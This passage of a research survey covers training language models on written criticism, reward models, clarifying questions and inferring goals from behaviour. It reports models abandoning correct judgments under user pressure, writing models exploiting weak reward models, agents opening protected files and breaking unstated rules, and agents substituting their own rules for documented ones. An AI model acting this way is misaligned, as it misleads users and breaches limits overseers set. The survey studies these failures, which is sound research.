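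Subtracting the average reward of the first answers, rather than the revised ones, lets the model learn even when criticism fixes every answer. Suppose two of eight first answers are correct, and all eight are correct after criticism. Subtracting the average revised reward gives each revised answer $1 - 1 = 0$, so the model learns nothing from the criticism. Subtracting the average first reward gives $1 - 0.25 = 0.75$. A revised answer that was still wrong would get $-0.25$, and training would make it less likely.

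In theory, each revised answer should also be weighted, because the model wrote it with the criticism in the prompt but is trained as if the criticism had not been there. These weights can become extreme for long answers. Song and colleagues found that the weights made training unstable, even when limited to a narrow range, and got better results without them.

The second method, feedback modelling, adds a loss term to ordinary reinforcement learning to train the model to predict the critic's comment. The term is $-\log \pi(c \mid x, y)$, where $c$ is the comment on answer $y$ to question $x$. For the job-loss draft, the model would learn to predict the comment "makes light of what he's going through". Every word of the comment contributes to training, even if the answer earned no reward. After training, the model can also criticise and revise its own answers without an outside critic, although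 in the experiments the improvement levelled off after a few rounds.

The learner was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, and the much larger Qwen3-235B wrote all the criticism. The tasks were logic puzzles (including Knights and Knaves, in which some characters always lie), competition mathematics and creative writing. The main baselines were GRPO with rewards alone and GRPO with the critic's comment and a second attempt in the same conversation. All scores below are for a single attempt without criticism.

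| Test | Untrained | Rewards alone | Comment in the conversation | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| Binary matrix | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| MATH500 (trained on DeepMath) | 37.6% | 55.8% | 57.8% | 59.8% | 63.6% |
| LitBench stories (out of 10) | 4.2 | 6.8 | 6.4 | 8.8 | 8.4 |

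On most tests, putting the comment in the conversation was no better than using rewards alone, because the model learned to use criticism that it would not have in the test. The new methods improved greatly on the puzzles and much less on mathematics. A third baseline, Feedback Descent, uses comments to improve text without changing the model's weights. It reached 8.25 on the stories but barely changed the puzzle scores.

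Song and colleagues also tried replacing each comment with a bare statement that the previous answer was correct or incorrect. Self-distillation did clearly worse, so the content of the comments mattered. But a model about thirty times the learner's size wrote those comments, and part of the gain may come from its knowledge of how to solve the puzzles. A person who writes "that can't be right" gives the learner much less information.

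In *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the same large model wrote the criticism. The paper's algorithm, GOLF, gathers all the failed attempts in a group, with the criticism of each, into one prompt, which the model being trained uses to write improved answers. If every attempt in the group failed but an improved answer succeeds, that answer replaces one of the failures, so the rewards are no longer all equal. GOLF also trains the model to improve answers.

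Huang and colleagues compared GOLF with training on 1-to-10 scores, comparisons with a reference answer, scores from a written rubric, and separate comments for each attempt. On chat and writing benchmarks, a model trained with GOLF averaged 50.2, against 40.9 for the best alternative. Nearly half of that gain came from one measure, a win rate adjusted for answer length. With a stronger starting model, the scores were 69.3 and 67.1. GOLF matched the final score of training on comparisons in less than half the training steps.

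### Training with the criticism in view

Tayal and colleagues describe a method called ALT, in which each training example includes the request, the criticism and the corrected answer. This keeps the objection to "everything happens for a reason" in the example, so the model can learn how such objections relate to changes in the text. But this trains the model to respond to criticism, and a later user may not offer any.

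Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without the corrected answer. They add the user's next message to the prompt as a hint, and measure how the hint changes the probability of each token (a word or part of a word) in the answer the model has already given:

$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

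Here $x$ is the conversation before the answer, $o$ is the user's next message, $y_i$ is the token being scored and $y_{<i}$ are the tokens before it. Training makes tokens with a negative $A_i$ less likely and tokens with a positive $A_i$ more likely. Suppose "Everything" had a 20% chance of starting the model's sentence, but only a 1% chance with the criticism in the prompt. Then $A_i = \log 0.05$, or about $-3$. The word "reason" gets almost no penalty, because it nearly always follows "everything happens for a", with or without the criticism.

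In one example, a user asks for only a yes or no, the model replies "YES, water is wet", and the user complains. The method can penalise the extra words without penalising the "YES", which a single score for the whole answer could not do. If the user's next message is instead about something else, the values stay close to zero and the model hardly changes.

In the main experiment, Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on 14,000 WildChat conversations with real people, selected because they contained signs of feedback. The gains were modest. Qwen3-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general chat, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, and its score for following precise instructions rose from 83.9% to 85.0%. Unselected conversations also helped Qwen3-8B, but less. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8 points on AlpacaEval but got slightly worse at hard mathematics and coding. The method depends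 on the model's understanding of the criticism, so a model that misinterprets a complaint will train on the misinterpretation.

The method adapted to individuals much faster, but this result comes from simulated users. After 50 messages from a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, the trained model's answers beat the original model's over 85% of the time.

### Reducing criticism to a reward

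A person can also express the objection to the draft as a score, such as 3 out of 10, or as a preference for another draft. This leaves out the reason but makes it easy to combine judgments from many people. Scoring each step of an answer shows where a fault is, and Tayal and colleagues report that step scores work substantially better than one score for the whole answer. Developers usually train a reward model to predict people's judgments and then use it to score new answers.

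A reward model can predict a person's judgment without identifying the reason for it. Wang and colleagues studied models that compare two answers, write a critique and choose the better one. They compared these critiques with ones that people had written for the same answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a flawed critique in 26% of the cases where it chose correctly, and a smaller specialised model did so in 44%. These figures may be too high, because the test counted a critique as flawed if it did not resemble the human one, and two sensible critics can notice different things. But a model choosing between only two answers can often be right by luck, and rewarding only the choice reinforces whatever reasoning came before it.

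Their remedy is a bonus for finding the same faults as the person:

$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the choice is wrong} \\ 1 & \text{if only the choice is right} \\ 1 + \lambda & \text{if the choice is right and the critiques match} \end{cases}$$

The constant $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the bonus. To decide whether the model's critique matches the human's, another language model lists the main points of each and calculates an F1 score, which is high only if most of the points in each critique also appear in the other. The score has to exceed 0.5 for the model to get the bonus. If a person makes two points and the model makes three, with one in common, the score is 0.4 and there is no bonus.

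Two models trained with this bonus predicted human choices better than copies trained on the choices alone. Since people wrote the critiques, this is fairly direct evidence that their reasons contain information their choices do not. The human critiques also made the models' reasoning easier to check. On 49 examples, GPT-5 mini was 49% accurate at judging whether a model's critique was sound, and 86% accurate when it could compare that critique with a human one.

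Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, used a version of Claude Opus in place of a human expert. Claude wrote long assessments of short stories and research plans, each ending in a score. They trained a smaller reward model to reproduce the whole assessment, then used its scores to train the writing model. From time to time, Claude assessed new work and they trained the reward model again.

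For the research plans, this matched training directly on the expert's scores while using a tenth as many expert assessments. For the stories, it achieved about 80% of the possible improvement with up to a twentieth as many. Reward models trained only on the expert's scores were much less robust, and the writing model learned sooner to produce work that they scored highly but the expert did not. In both versions the writing model received only a number, so the benefit came from training the reward model on the reasons behind the scores.

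### When the criticism is wrong

A model that learns from criticism may follow bad criticism too. Tayal and colleagues point out that the methods that preserve a critique's full wording carry this risk, because they train a model to follow critiques.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested how easily 15 language models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, would abandon a judgment. Each model chose the better of two chatbot answers and explained its choice. In one condition, the next message described the choice correctly but pressed the model to change it. Among the 13 models with usable results, the median model changed its choice 91% of the time. In another condition, the message calmly claimed that the model had chosen the other answer. Nine of the 15 models accepted this claim at most 1.5% of the time. Most models could therefore identify their choice but abandoned it under pressure. Changing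 the choice was not always a mistake, because which answer is better can be a matter of taste.

Undeserved thanks can do as much damage as mistaken criticism. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) trained small models each night on the attempts from that day that simulated users seemed to approve of. A separate program classified the users' reactions, and one version of it counted polite ways of giving up as approval. Three of the five models that relied on that version collapsed after the first night's training. In a customer service test, the program classified the reactions correctly, but the customers could not see whether the agent had done what they asked, so they thanked it for failures. These failures made up 80% of what the model learned from.

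One remedy is to ignore unclear feedback. Kongsilp built another version of the program that first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of the five models using it did nearly as well as models trained on the true outcomes. But clear verdicts were scarce, and by day 60 performance had dropped to the level of models that judged their own work. Interpreting reactions more accurately also can't help if the customer doesn't know what happened.

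Checking the result is a stronger safeguard when it is possible. In Song and colleagues' self-distillation, if a revised answer follows bad criticism and turns out wrong, it gets a negative weight, so training makes it less likely. This works for a puzzle with a known solution, but a message to a friend has no such solution to check against. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot by itself distinguish honest feedback from an attempt to corrupt the model. They suggest adding principles to the prompt used to interpret the feedback, but did not test this. Tayal and colleagues call for systems to verify where feedback came from and decide how much to trust it.

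### When people's reasons are not their real ones

The critic may also be sincere but wrong about their own reasons. In an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson (1977), which Wu recounts, people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position. They described differences that did not exist.

Johansson and colleagues later found what they called choice blindness. People chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenters secretly swapped the faces before asking them to explain their choice. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many gave detailed reasons for a choice they had not made.

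Wu repeated this with the kind of judgment that developers use to train chatbots. Fifty people chose between pairs of AI answers and then explained their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page presented the rejected answer as the chosen one. Participants missed 91% of these swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, the participant praised its "specific and accurate information". People wrote about as much, and took about as long, when explaining a swapped answer as when explaining their real choice.

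The experiment does not support Wu's doubts about the choices themselves, because each choice was recorded before the swap, and nobody swaps the answers in ordinary data collection. It gives more direct reason to doubt people's explanations, since a fluent and specific reason is weak evidence of why someone chose as they did. Methods that train on written critiques rely on those reasons.

One reply is that some participants' explanations fitted the answer they had originally chosen rather than the one on the screen, so people can still give their real reason even if they miss the swap. The answers also concerned unfamiliar topics, on which few people hold firm views. In similar experiments on moral and political attitudes, participants noticed between a third and a half of the swaps. Experts who criticise work in their own field may do better still, though Wu did not test any.

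A reason can also be useful without being the real cause of a choice. A driver who avoids a bridge because "bridges ice over" may really dislike heights, but it is still true that bridges ice over. A reason about a preference is harder to check, but it can be compared with later choices. If the person who objected to "everything happens for a reason" because it made light of a friend's trouble happily sends "every cloud has a silver lining" the next week, that was probably not the real objection.

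Even this check has a weakness, because giving a reason can change the preference. Wu cites experiments in which people who had accepted a swapped face favoured it in later choices. Wu suggests having people state their criteria before they choose, so that they have less opportunity to invent reasons that fit their choice.

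## Stating goals, and the questions that fill the gaps

People can tell an AI what they want before it starts, but they seldom say all of it. A request is underspecified when it omits something the AI needs to do what the person wants, or leaves it ambiguous. A chatbot that fills the gap with a bad guess wastes one reply, but an agent that works through a task in many steps, using files and other software, may send invitations or overwrite data before anyone notices the mistake.

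### What each kind of omission costs

*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates three kinds of information in a request. The goal is the finished result, such as a report or a set of file permissions. The context is what the agent has to find and use, such as which of several spreadsheets is the official one. The constraints limit how the agent may do the work, for example by putting some files off limits.

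They adapted 48 office and computing tasks and wrote one complete version of each, plus six in which the goal, the context or the constraints are missing or ambiguous. For example, the complete version of one task is a request for the number of lines in a file. The ambiguous-goal version is a request for "a suitable summary" of the file, and the missing-goal version gives only the file's location. Five language models attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses (programs that pass information to a model and carry out its actions), for a total of 20,160 runs.

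Huang and colleagues scored every run against the complete version. A run counted as successful only if it was both completed and compliant. It was completed if it produced the required result by the required steps, and compliant if it broke none of the constraints, including any the agent had never seen.

| Version of the request | Completed | Compliant | Successful | Agent asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
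| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| Ambiguous constraints | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% |
| Missing constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% |

Unclear goals cut completion by 57.2 percentage points, averaged over the missing and ambiguous versions. Most of these runs broke no rules but failed to produce the required result. The scoring was also rather harsh. Someone who asks for a suitable summary might be happy with a word count, but it would be scored as a failure. An agent that stopped to ask a question usually failed too, because nobody answered.

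Unclear context cut completion by 51.3 points. It also made the agents process the most text, about 60% more than with complete requests, probably because they had to find and compare possible sources.

When constraints were unclear, completion fell by only 2.1 points, but compliance fell by 73.0. When constraints were missing, agents finished slightly more often than with the complete request, but they broke a rule in every run they finished.

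That last result probably overstates the danger of forgetting to mention a rule. In one task, an agent has to find times for a meeting, and the complete request forbids it to open certain protected files. The missing-constraint version drops the ban, but it also tells the agent to use any "readiness or validation material that appears useful", which is how the protected files are labelled. The tool descriptions also no longer warn that the files contain private data, so an agent that opened them was arguably following its instructions.

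### Why agents seldom ask about constraints

The agents asked a question in 31.8% of the runs with a missing goal, but in only 4.9% of those with missing constraints. A missing goal is easy to notice because the agent has nothing to produce, whereas a request with a missing constraint looks complete. If an agent never considers that a file might be off limits, it isn't uncertain about opening it, so it doesn't ask.

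Checking the finished work may not reveal the mistake either. In one task, a model wrote twelve reports from a website's access logs, some in response to complete requests and others in response to ambiguous ones. The reports were identical byte for byte, although the model had opened secret material in only some of the runs.

Huang and colleagues also estimated how much answers to the agent's questions would have helped. For each run in which the agent asked a question, they substituted the average result of the same model and harness on the complete version of the task. This raised the success rate from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2% when the constraints were missing. Even these estimates are optimistic, because they are based on the assumption that the answer supplies everything missing, and they don't account for any rule the agent broke before it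 asked.

How often agents asked depended more on the harness than on the model. Agents in the NullClaw harness asked in 26.6% of the underspecified runs, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three harnesses. Developers may therefore be able to make an agent ask more often without retraining the model. Huang and colleagues recommend that users state at the start what the agent may do and which data it may use, since it is unlikely to ask.

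### Asking, assuming and failing to notice

Agents that do notice a gap often fill it themselves. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied deep research agents, which search the literature and write long reports with citations. To see what people leave out, they collected two weeks of queries from three junior researchers and compared the first version of each query with the last. The last version added information in 176 cases. In these cases, 45% of the first versions lacked the scope (such as a period or population), 37% lacked a precise technical term, and 33% lacked a preference about the answer (such as the criteria for a comparison).

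Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of information from the questions in three benchmarks and gave both versions to three agents. One question was which countries adopted home delivery of HIV drugs during the COVID-19 pandemic. Without the mention of the pandemic, it is much broader.

The reports on the shortened questions covered less of what the original questions needed, especially when the scope or technical terms were missing. Removing preferences usually made little difference. The citations supported the claims about as often as before, so a reader who checks the sources may find them sound and not realise that the report answers a different question. Fewer of the agents' search terms came from the user's question, and more came from neither the question nor anything the agents had read, so the agents were probably filling the gaps with associations learned in training.

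An agent could ask the user, state an assumption and carry on, or carry on with no sign of having noticed the gap. All three agents most often did the last of these. When they did notice a gap, they usually stated an assumption. In three of the four kinds of shortened question, reports with stated assumptions lost more quality than reports that showed no sign of noticing the gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may notice only the more serious gaps, so stating assumptions may not have caused the larger loss. A stated assumption also gives the reader something to correct, which the scores did not measure.

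### Treating the instruction as evidence

Sometimes an agent can fill a gap without asking or guessing, because the answer is in the files. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an online shop whose checkout keeps timing out. The owner tells an agent to "Add a retry module to pay again". The shop's logs show that most of these payments went through and only the confirmation was lost, so a simple retry would charge customers twice. Asking the owner would not help, because the owner has not worked this out either. The agent has to treat the instruction as evidence of what the owner wants, which is for each order to be paid for exactly once.

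In 100 real sessions between programmers and coding agents, Liu and colleagues found that 56% of the first instructions left out requirements that later proved necessary. The agent could have inferred from the project itself 52% of the useful requirements that users added later, but it could have learned the rest only from the user.

To test this ability, they built 64 software and research tasks with five requirements each. An agent could find every requirement in the project, but the instruction covered at most two of them. Eight leading models attempted the tasks with this partial instruction and with a full specification. On the first attempt, the share of tasks in which a model met all five requirements was 53 to 67 percentage points lower with the partial instruction. GPT-5.6-Sol, for example, met all five in 64.1% of tasks with the full specification and 10.9% with the partial instruction.

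After each failure, a simulated user described a visible consequence, such as a customer being charged twice. The best-performing model scored 62.5% after four attempts, compared with 81.3% in one attempt when it had the full specification. Agents often fixed the case the user had complained about without finding the rule behind it.

Telling the models to treat the instruction as evidence, rather than as a complete specification, raised the share of requirements they met on the first attempt by 16 to 34 percentage points. But agents often had the evidence and mishandled it, as in 72 of 100 failures that Liu and colleagues audited. In 25, the agent replaced a rule documented in the project with one of its own. In 21, the agent ran a test that showed the fault but never fixed it.

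These tasks reward an agent for reading records that nobody mentioned, the same habit that led agents to open protected files in AM-Bench. Searching records is a good way to find missing information when it takes little effort and is clearly allowed. Otherwise, or when only the person knows the answer, the agent has to ask or try to infer the goal from what the person does.

### When a question is worth asking

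A question takes up the person's time, so it should improve the result by more than it costs. The value of information is how much better the expected outcome becomes if the AI learns something before it acts. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, define the value of asking question $a$ after a conversation $h$ as

$$V(a \mid h) = \mathbb{E}_{o \mid h,a}\Big[\max_{y}\, \mathbb{E}[U(y) \mid h,a,o]\Big] - \max_{y}\, \mathbb{E}[U(y) \mid h]$$

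where $y$ is a possible result, $U(y)$ is its worth to the person, $o$ is the person's answer and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average weighted by probability. The last term is the best the AI can expect if it acts now. The term before it is the best the AI can expect once it has heard the answer, averaged over the answers the person might give.

Suppose someone tells an assistant to "send the draft to Sam", and there are two Sams. The assistant estimates a 70% chance that the person means Sam in accounts and a 30% chance that they mean Sam the lawyer. Sending the draft to the right Sam is worth 10, and sending it to the wrong one is worth nothing. If the assistant acts now, it will choose Sam in accounts, with an expected value of $0.7 \times 10 = 7$. If it asks first and the answer is certain to be right, the expected value is 10. The question is therefore worth 3, and the assistant should ask only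 if the inconvenience of asking is less than that.

Answers can be wrong. If the person replies in a hurry and names the right Sam only 80% of the time, following the answer is worth 8 on average, so the question is worth 1.

The question is also worth less if the assistant is already fairly sure. At odds of 95 to 5, it can expect 9.5 without asking, so even a perfect answer adds only 0.5. An answer that is right 80% of the time adds nothing, because it cannot change what the assistant does. If the person said "the lawyer", accounts would still have a probability of about 83% by Bayes' rule, and the assistant would still send the draft to accounts.

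Being fairly sure is not enough when a mistake would do serious harm. Suppose the draft is confidential and sending it to the wrong Sam has a value of −50. If the system is 95% sure which Sam is meant, acting now is worth $0.95 \times 10 - 0.05 \times 50 = 7$. A perfect answer to a clarifying question would raise this to 10, so the answer is again worth 3.

The arithmetic is easy, but an assistant seldom knows the odds or how much each result matters to the person. M R and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for a picture of a family having breakfast. The assistant could ask what the family is eating or what kind of wood the table is made of. If the picture is for a furniture catalogue, the table matters more, though the food may seem the more obvious thing to ask about. The burden of a question also varies, for instance with how busy the person is, which some systems try to judge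 from sensors.

### Training an assistant to ask

M R and colleagues trained an assistant to choose its questions by giving it requests from which they had removed known details. They used detailed descriptions that people had written of photographs. The training had five steps:

1. A language model split each description into separate details and wrote a yes-or-no check for each one, such as "Is the car red?"
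2. The program hid between 1 and 15 of the details, choosing important ones more often, and a language model rewrote the rest as an ordinary request for a picture.
3. The assistant, a small model called Qwen3-8B, asked one question for each hidden detail. Another model played the user. It could see the full description, but its instructions were to answer only what the assistant asked and never to volunteer anything.
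4. The assistant wrote a final description of the picture it thought the user wanted.
5. A judge, also a language model, applied the checks for the hidden details. The reward was the share that the final description contained, so recovering 6 details out of 10 earned 0.6.

The assistant had 32 separate conversations about each request, and training compared each conversation's reward with the group's average, as in GRPO. A detail that is easy to guess from the request appears in most of the final descriptions, so it raises the average and gets little credit. The credit goes mainly to questions that uncover details the other conversations missed.

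On 78 new descriptions, the untrained assistant recovered 27.7% of the hidden details and the trained one 78.2%. When neither could ask questions, they recovered 14.8% and 13.6% respectively, so the training had improved the assistant's questions rather than its guesses.

It did not teach the assistant when to stop. When the assistant could choose how many questions to ask, it usually asked too few and recovered fewer details. This is not surprising, since it had always had a fixed number of questions in training. M R and colleagues also trained a version with simulated users who might lose patience at any point, expecting it to learn to ask the most valuable questions first. With impatient users, this version recovered 65.9% of the details, slightly less than the 69.1% recovered by the version trained with patient users.

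They then ran a preregistered study, with the plan published beforehand. Each of the 76 participants completed six sessions, three with the trained assistant and three with the untrained one, for a total of 456. In each session, participants tried to get an image generator to reproduce a photograph they could see. They wrote a request, answered as many of the assistant's questions as they liked, up to 15, and then saw the generated picture.

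People answered fewer questions per session with the trained assistant than with the untrained one (2.81 compared with 4.90), and their sessions were shorter (440 seconds compared with 534). The trained assistant's questions also improved the results about twice as much, though the improvement was small with both assistants. M R and colleagues measured how much closer the final description was to the reference description than the person's first request was, on a scale where identical texts score 1. The gain was 0.035 with the trained assistant and 0.018 with the untrained one. For the pictures themselves, the gains were 0.016 and 0.009.

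The trained assistant asked fewer questions, but the average session contained more dialogue, 267 words instead of 195, because its questions were about 21 words longer and people's answers about 17 words longer. The reward did not penalize length, so training did not push the assistant to keep its questions short. M R and colleagues think people stopped sooner because they felt they had said enough, but the longer questions may also have tired them.

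The task was easier than most real requests in one respect, because people could look at exactly what they wanted throughout. Someone designing a poster may not know what they want until they see a draft. The study also compared the assistant only with an untrained version of itself, and did not measure whether people were happier with the pictures.

### Which questions people can answer

A question doesn't help if the person cannot answer it, however valuable the answer would be. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied this with real reports of software faults. When they removed information from the reports, a coding agent's success rate at fixing the faults fell from 43.8% to 23.7%. Details of the error, such as the crash message, seemed to matter most, although the uncertainty was too large to rank the types of information firmly.

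They counted a question as answerable if the full report contained the answer and the shortened one did not. They then looked for differences between the answerable and unanswerable questions that GPT-5 and a smaller model had asked. The differences were small but formed four patterns:

| Answerable questions ask for | Answerable example | Unanswerable example |
|---|---|---|
| Something the person can share | "Share the stack trace" (a record of what the program was doing when it failed) | "What is the middleware execution order?" |
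| A precise fact | "Which Python version?" | "What is the optimal version?" |
| Something small | "Provide a 10-line script demonstrating this" | "Describe your entire architecture" |
| Something the person can do or see | "Run pytest -v and share output" (a command that tests the program) | "What would happen if you refactored?" |

As the agent asked more questions, its success levelled off and the share of answerable questions fell. Vijayvargiya and colleagues therefore trained a small model, CLARITI, to ask a few good ones. They rewarded it for asking questions that the report had not already answered, that were specific to the fault, that the user could answer, and that concerned the most useful kinds of information.

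On 250 shortened reports, the coding agent fixed 22.4% of the faults with no questions, 35.6% after GPT-5 asked an average of 5.1 questions, and 36.8% after CLARITI asked an average of 3.0. With the full reports, it fixed 41.6%. GPT-5 and CLARITI were about equally useful, since their results differed by only three faults, but CLARITI asked 41% fewer questions. With a version of CLARITI trained without the reward for answerable questions, the agent fixed only 24.4%, barely more than with no questions.

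For one report, GPT-5 asked only questions that the user could not answer, and CLARITI asked none, which was the better choice.

The users in this study were simulated and knew only what was in the full report. A real person might know less, having forgotten which version they were using. They might also find out more, for example by running a test the agent asks for.

Asking several questions at once can save time. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested coding models from 2025 and earlier on short programming problems with missing or vague details. GPT-5-Coder tended to put several questions in one message, and settled a missing requirement after 1.5 exchanges on average. Qwen2.5-Coder took 2.4 because it asked about one thing at a time and identified what else it needed only after getting an answer. However, a message with several questions takes longer to read, and a question that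 depends on an earlier answer has to wait for it.

Li and colleagues also found that vague words, such as "clean up" or "fast", caused slightly more failures than missing information when a model wrote the program without asking questions. In AM-Bench, missing information did more damage than ambiguous information, so which is worse seems to depend on the task. But a request with either a vague word or an unstated constraint looks complete.

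The best time for an agent to ask a question is usually after it has read what is readily available and before it does anything that depends on the answer. If it asks sooner, the answer may already be in the files, and if it waits longer, it may have to undo work or find that it can't. One agent in AM-Bench did this well when a request didn't say what permissions a shared folder should have. It listed its tools, read the existing policy, and asked which permissions the person wanted before changing anything.

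### A lasting record of goals

Questions like these fill a gap for one task, but the same gap may return in the next conversation. Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026), in *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration*, propose that AI systems at work keep a lasting record of people's goals that those people can read and edit. They all work at Microsoft and have not yet tested the idea.

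The record would answer seven questions about each goal: what the person wants to achieve, who is responsible, who else is involved, when and where the work happens, why the person wants it, and how they plan to get there. "Why" links a goal to the broader goals it serves, and "how" links it to smaller ones. For example, a person might want a report summarised to prepare for a meeting that could help them win a contract. An assistant that knew this could emphasise what the client cares about. If the summary were for a new colleague, the assistant could explain the background instead.

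Goals that the person has stated or approved would be marked as such, and goals the AI has inferred from documents and messages would remain provisional until the person accepts them. Both sources are worth using. Molinaro and colleagues cite research in which people asked to list their objectives left out some that they later recognised as important, so suggestions from an AI could help. But they also cite an experiment in which people were less likely to act on goals written by an AI than on their own, even when the AI's goals were equally relevant and better worded.

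A good record would reduce the need for questions. If it showed that the draft was part of the annual budget, the odds between the two Sams might start at 95 to 5 instead of 70 to 30. The assistant should still ask when two plausible readings would lead to very different actions. It should also show the person any goal that has substantially changed its plan.

The record also has to stay current, which is difficult because goals change as people work. If the budget was finished last week and the draft is now a contract, the same record would make the assistant confidently wrong, with little reason to ask the question that would reveal the mistake. Asking people to confirm every change would burden them, and letting the AI update the record on its own would introduce errors. Documents and messages mostly show what someone has already done, not what they want to happen next. Some work, such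 as research, also goes better when its goals stay vague for a while. Even with an accurate record, an agent may fail to act on it.

Privacy may be the harder problem. Such a record would bring together information now scattered across messages, meetings and files, and an employer could use it to monitor people or to decide what they should be working towards. Molinaro and colleagues say that managers, coworkers and AI systems should not automatically see every goal, and that an inferred goal should not have the same standing as one the person has approved. Those limits would matter most for goals that people would never write down. An employee who is thinking of leaving would not enter "find another job" as a goal, but an AI that reads their documents and messages might infer it and add it to the record.

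## Inferring goals from what people do

People often reveal a goal before they state it, and some goals are never stated. Chakraborti, Kambhampati and colleagues point out in *AI Challenges in Human-Robot Cognitive Teaming* (2017) that goals in a team tend to arise on the spot, and that making people report them constantly would add to their mental load. In one of their search-and-rescue scenarios, a robot works out that its human partner is about to break open a door, and moves to catch a board that would otherwise fall on the partner. The partner has not asked for help, so the robot can infer the goal only from the situation and the partner's behaviour.

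### From behaviour back to goals

Reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that scores well on a given reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning reverses this by looking for a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. If someone makes coffee every morning, for example, an algorithm can infer that coffee scores highly for them.

The simplest version assumes that people always choose the best option. Each choice then rules out every reward function under which another option would have scored higher. This assumption leaves no room for mistakes, so researchers commonly use the noisily rational model described earlier, in which the probability of picking an option is proportional to exp(β × reward). A higher β means the person picks the highest-reward option more consistently.

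Suppose a car's software tries to learn what the driver wants from the evening commute. Under goal A, a quiet drive, the detour along the river scores 2 and the direct road 0. Under goal B, getting home soon, the detour scores 0 and the direct road 1. The software starts with even odds, and the driver takes the detour. If β = 1, the probability of a detour is $e^2/(e^2+e^0) = 0.88$ under goal A and $e^0/(e^0+e^1) = 0.27$ under goal B. Bayes' rule then gives

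$$P(A \mid \text{detour}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.88}{0.5 \times 0.88 + 0.5 \times 0.27} = 0.77.$$

The result depends heavily on β. The last column below adds a second evening, on which the driver takes the direct road.

| Assumed β | Chance of a detour under A | Chance of a detour under B | Belief in A after a detour | Belief in A after a detour, then the direct road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
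| 1 | 88% | 27% | 77% | 35% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 4.7% | 95% | 5% |

If the driver's true β is 1, software that assumes 3 will be overconfident. After one detour, it puts the chance that A is wrong at about 5%, when the real chance is 23%. It will also overreact to exceptions. A driver who wants a quiet drive still takes the direct road on 12% of evenings, but the software estimates 0.25%, so a single trip on the direct road lowers its probability for A from 95% to 5%. Overconfidence also makes the software underestimate the value of a clarifying question, so it may not ask one when it should.

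Assuming too low a β is usually a milder mistake, because the software only learns more slowly. At β = 0, it treats every trip as a random choice and learns nothing.

### Reading many kinds of behaviour as choices

The same calculation works for any behaviour that designers can describe as a choice. Jeon and colleagues do this for a wide range of signals, including these:

| What the person does | What they could have done | Robot behaviour it stands for |
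|---|---|---|
| Picks one of two paths the robot shows them | Pick the other path | The path they picked |
| Demonstrates a task | Demonstrate it in any other way | The demonstration itself |
| Pushes the robot's arm | Push it by a different amount or in a different direction | The planned path, bent smoothly through the new position |
| Says "Avoid the rug" | Give any other instruction | Any path that stays off the rug |
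| Scolds the robot | Praise it | Whatever the person had expected it to do |

Considering what else a person could have said is especially helpful for interpreting language. A robot that never moves obeys the instruction "Do not go into the water", but someone who wanted it to stay still would probably have said so. The last row reflects experiments in which people rewarded and punished a robot based on how well it did compared with what they expected. A robot that treats scolding as a fixed penalty would misunderstand a person who scolds it for a decent attempt because they expected a better one.

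To combine several signals, a robot can multiply their likelihoods, with a separate β for each type. This assumes that the signals are independent given the reward function. The same method lets the robot choose which type of feedback to ask for. In simulations by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were the most informative when the robot knew little, and comparisons became more useful later for fine-tuning. The person's choice of feedback type is also evidence. If someone hits the off switch when they could have nudged the arm, that suggests a nudge would not have been enough.

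Signals that nobody chooses, such as a brain response to a robot's mistake, fit this model less naturally.

### Learning from a push

Most robots that work near people treat a push as a disturbance. The robot's arm gives way and then returns to its planned path, so a person who dislikes the path has to keep pushing. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) treats the push as evidence that the robot has the wrong reward function.

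Their robot scores a path by adding up its features, such as how close a coffee cup stays to the table, each multiplied by a weight. When someone pushes the arm, the robot bends its planned path smoothly in the direction of the push and takes the result as the path the person intended. It then updates the weights:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{new}} = \hat\theta_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,\big(\Phi(\xi_h) - \Phi(\xi_r)\big)$$

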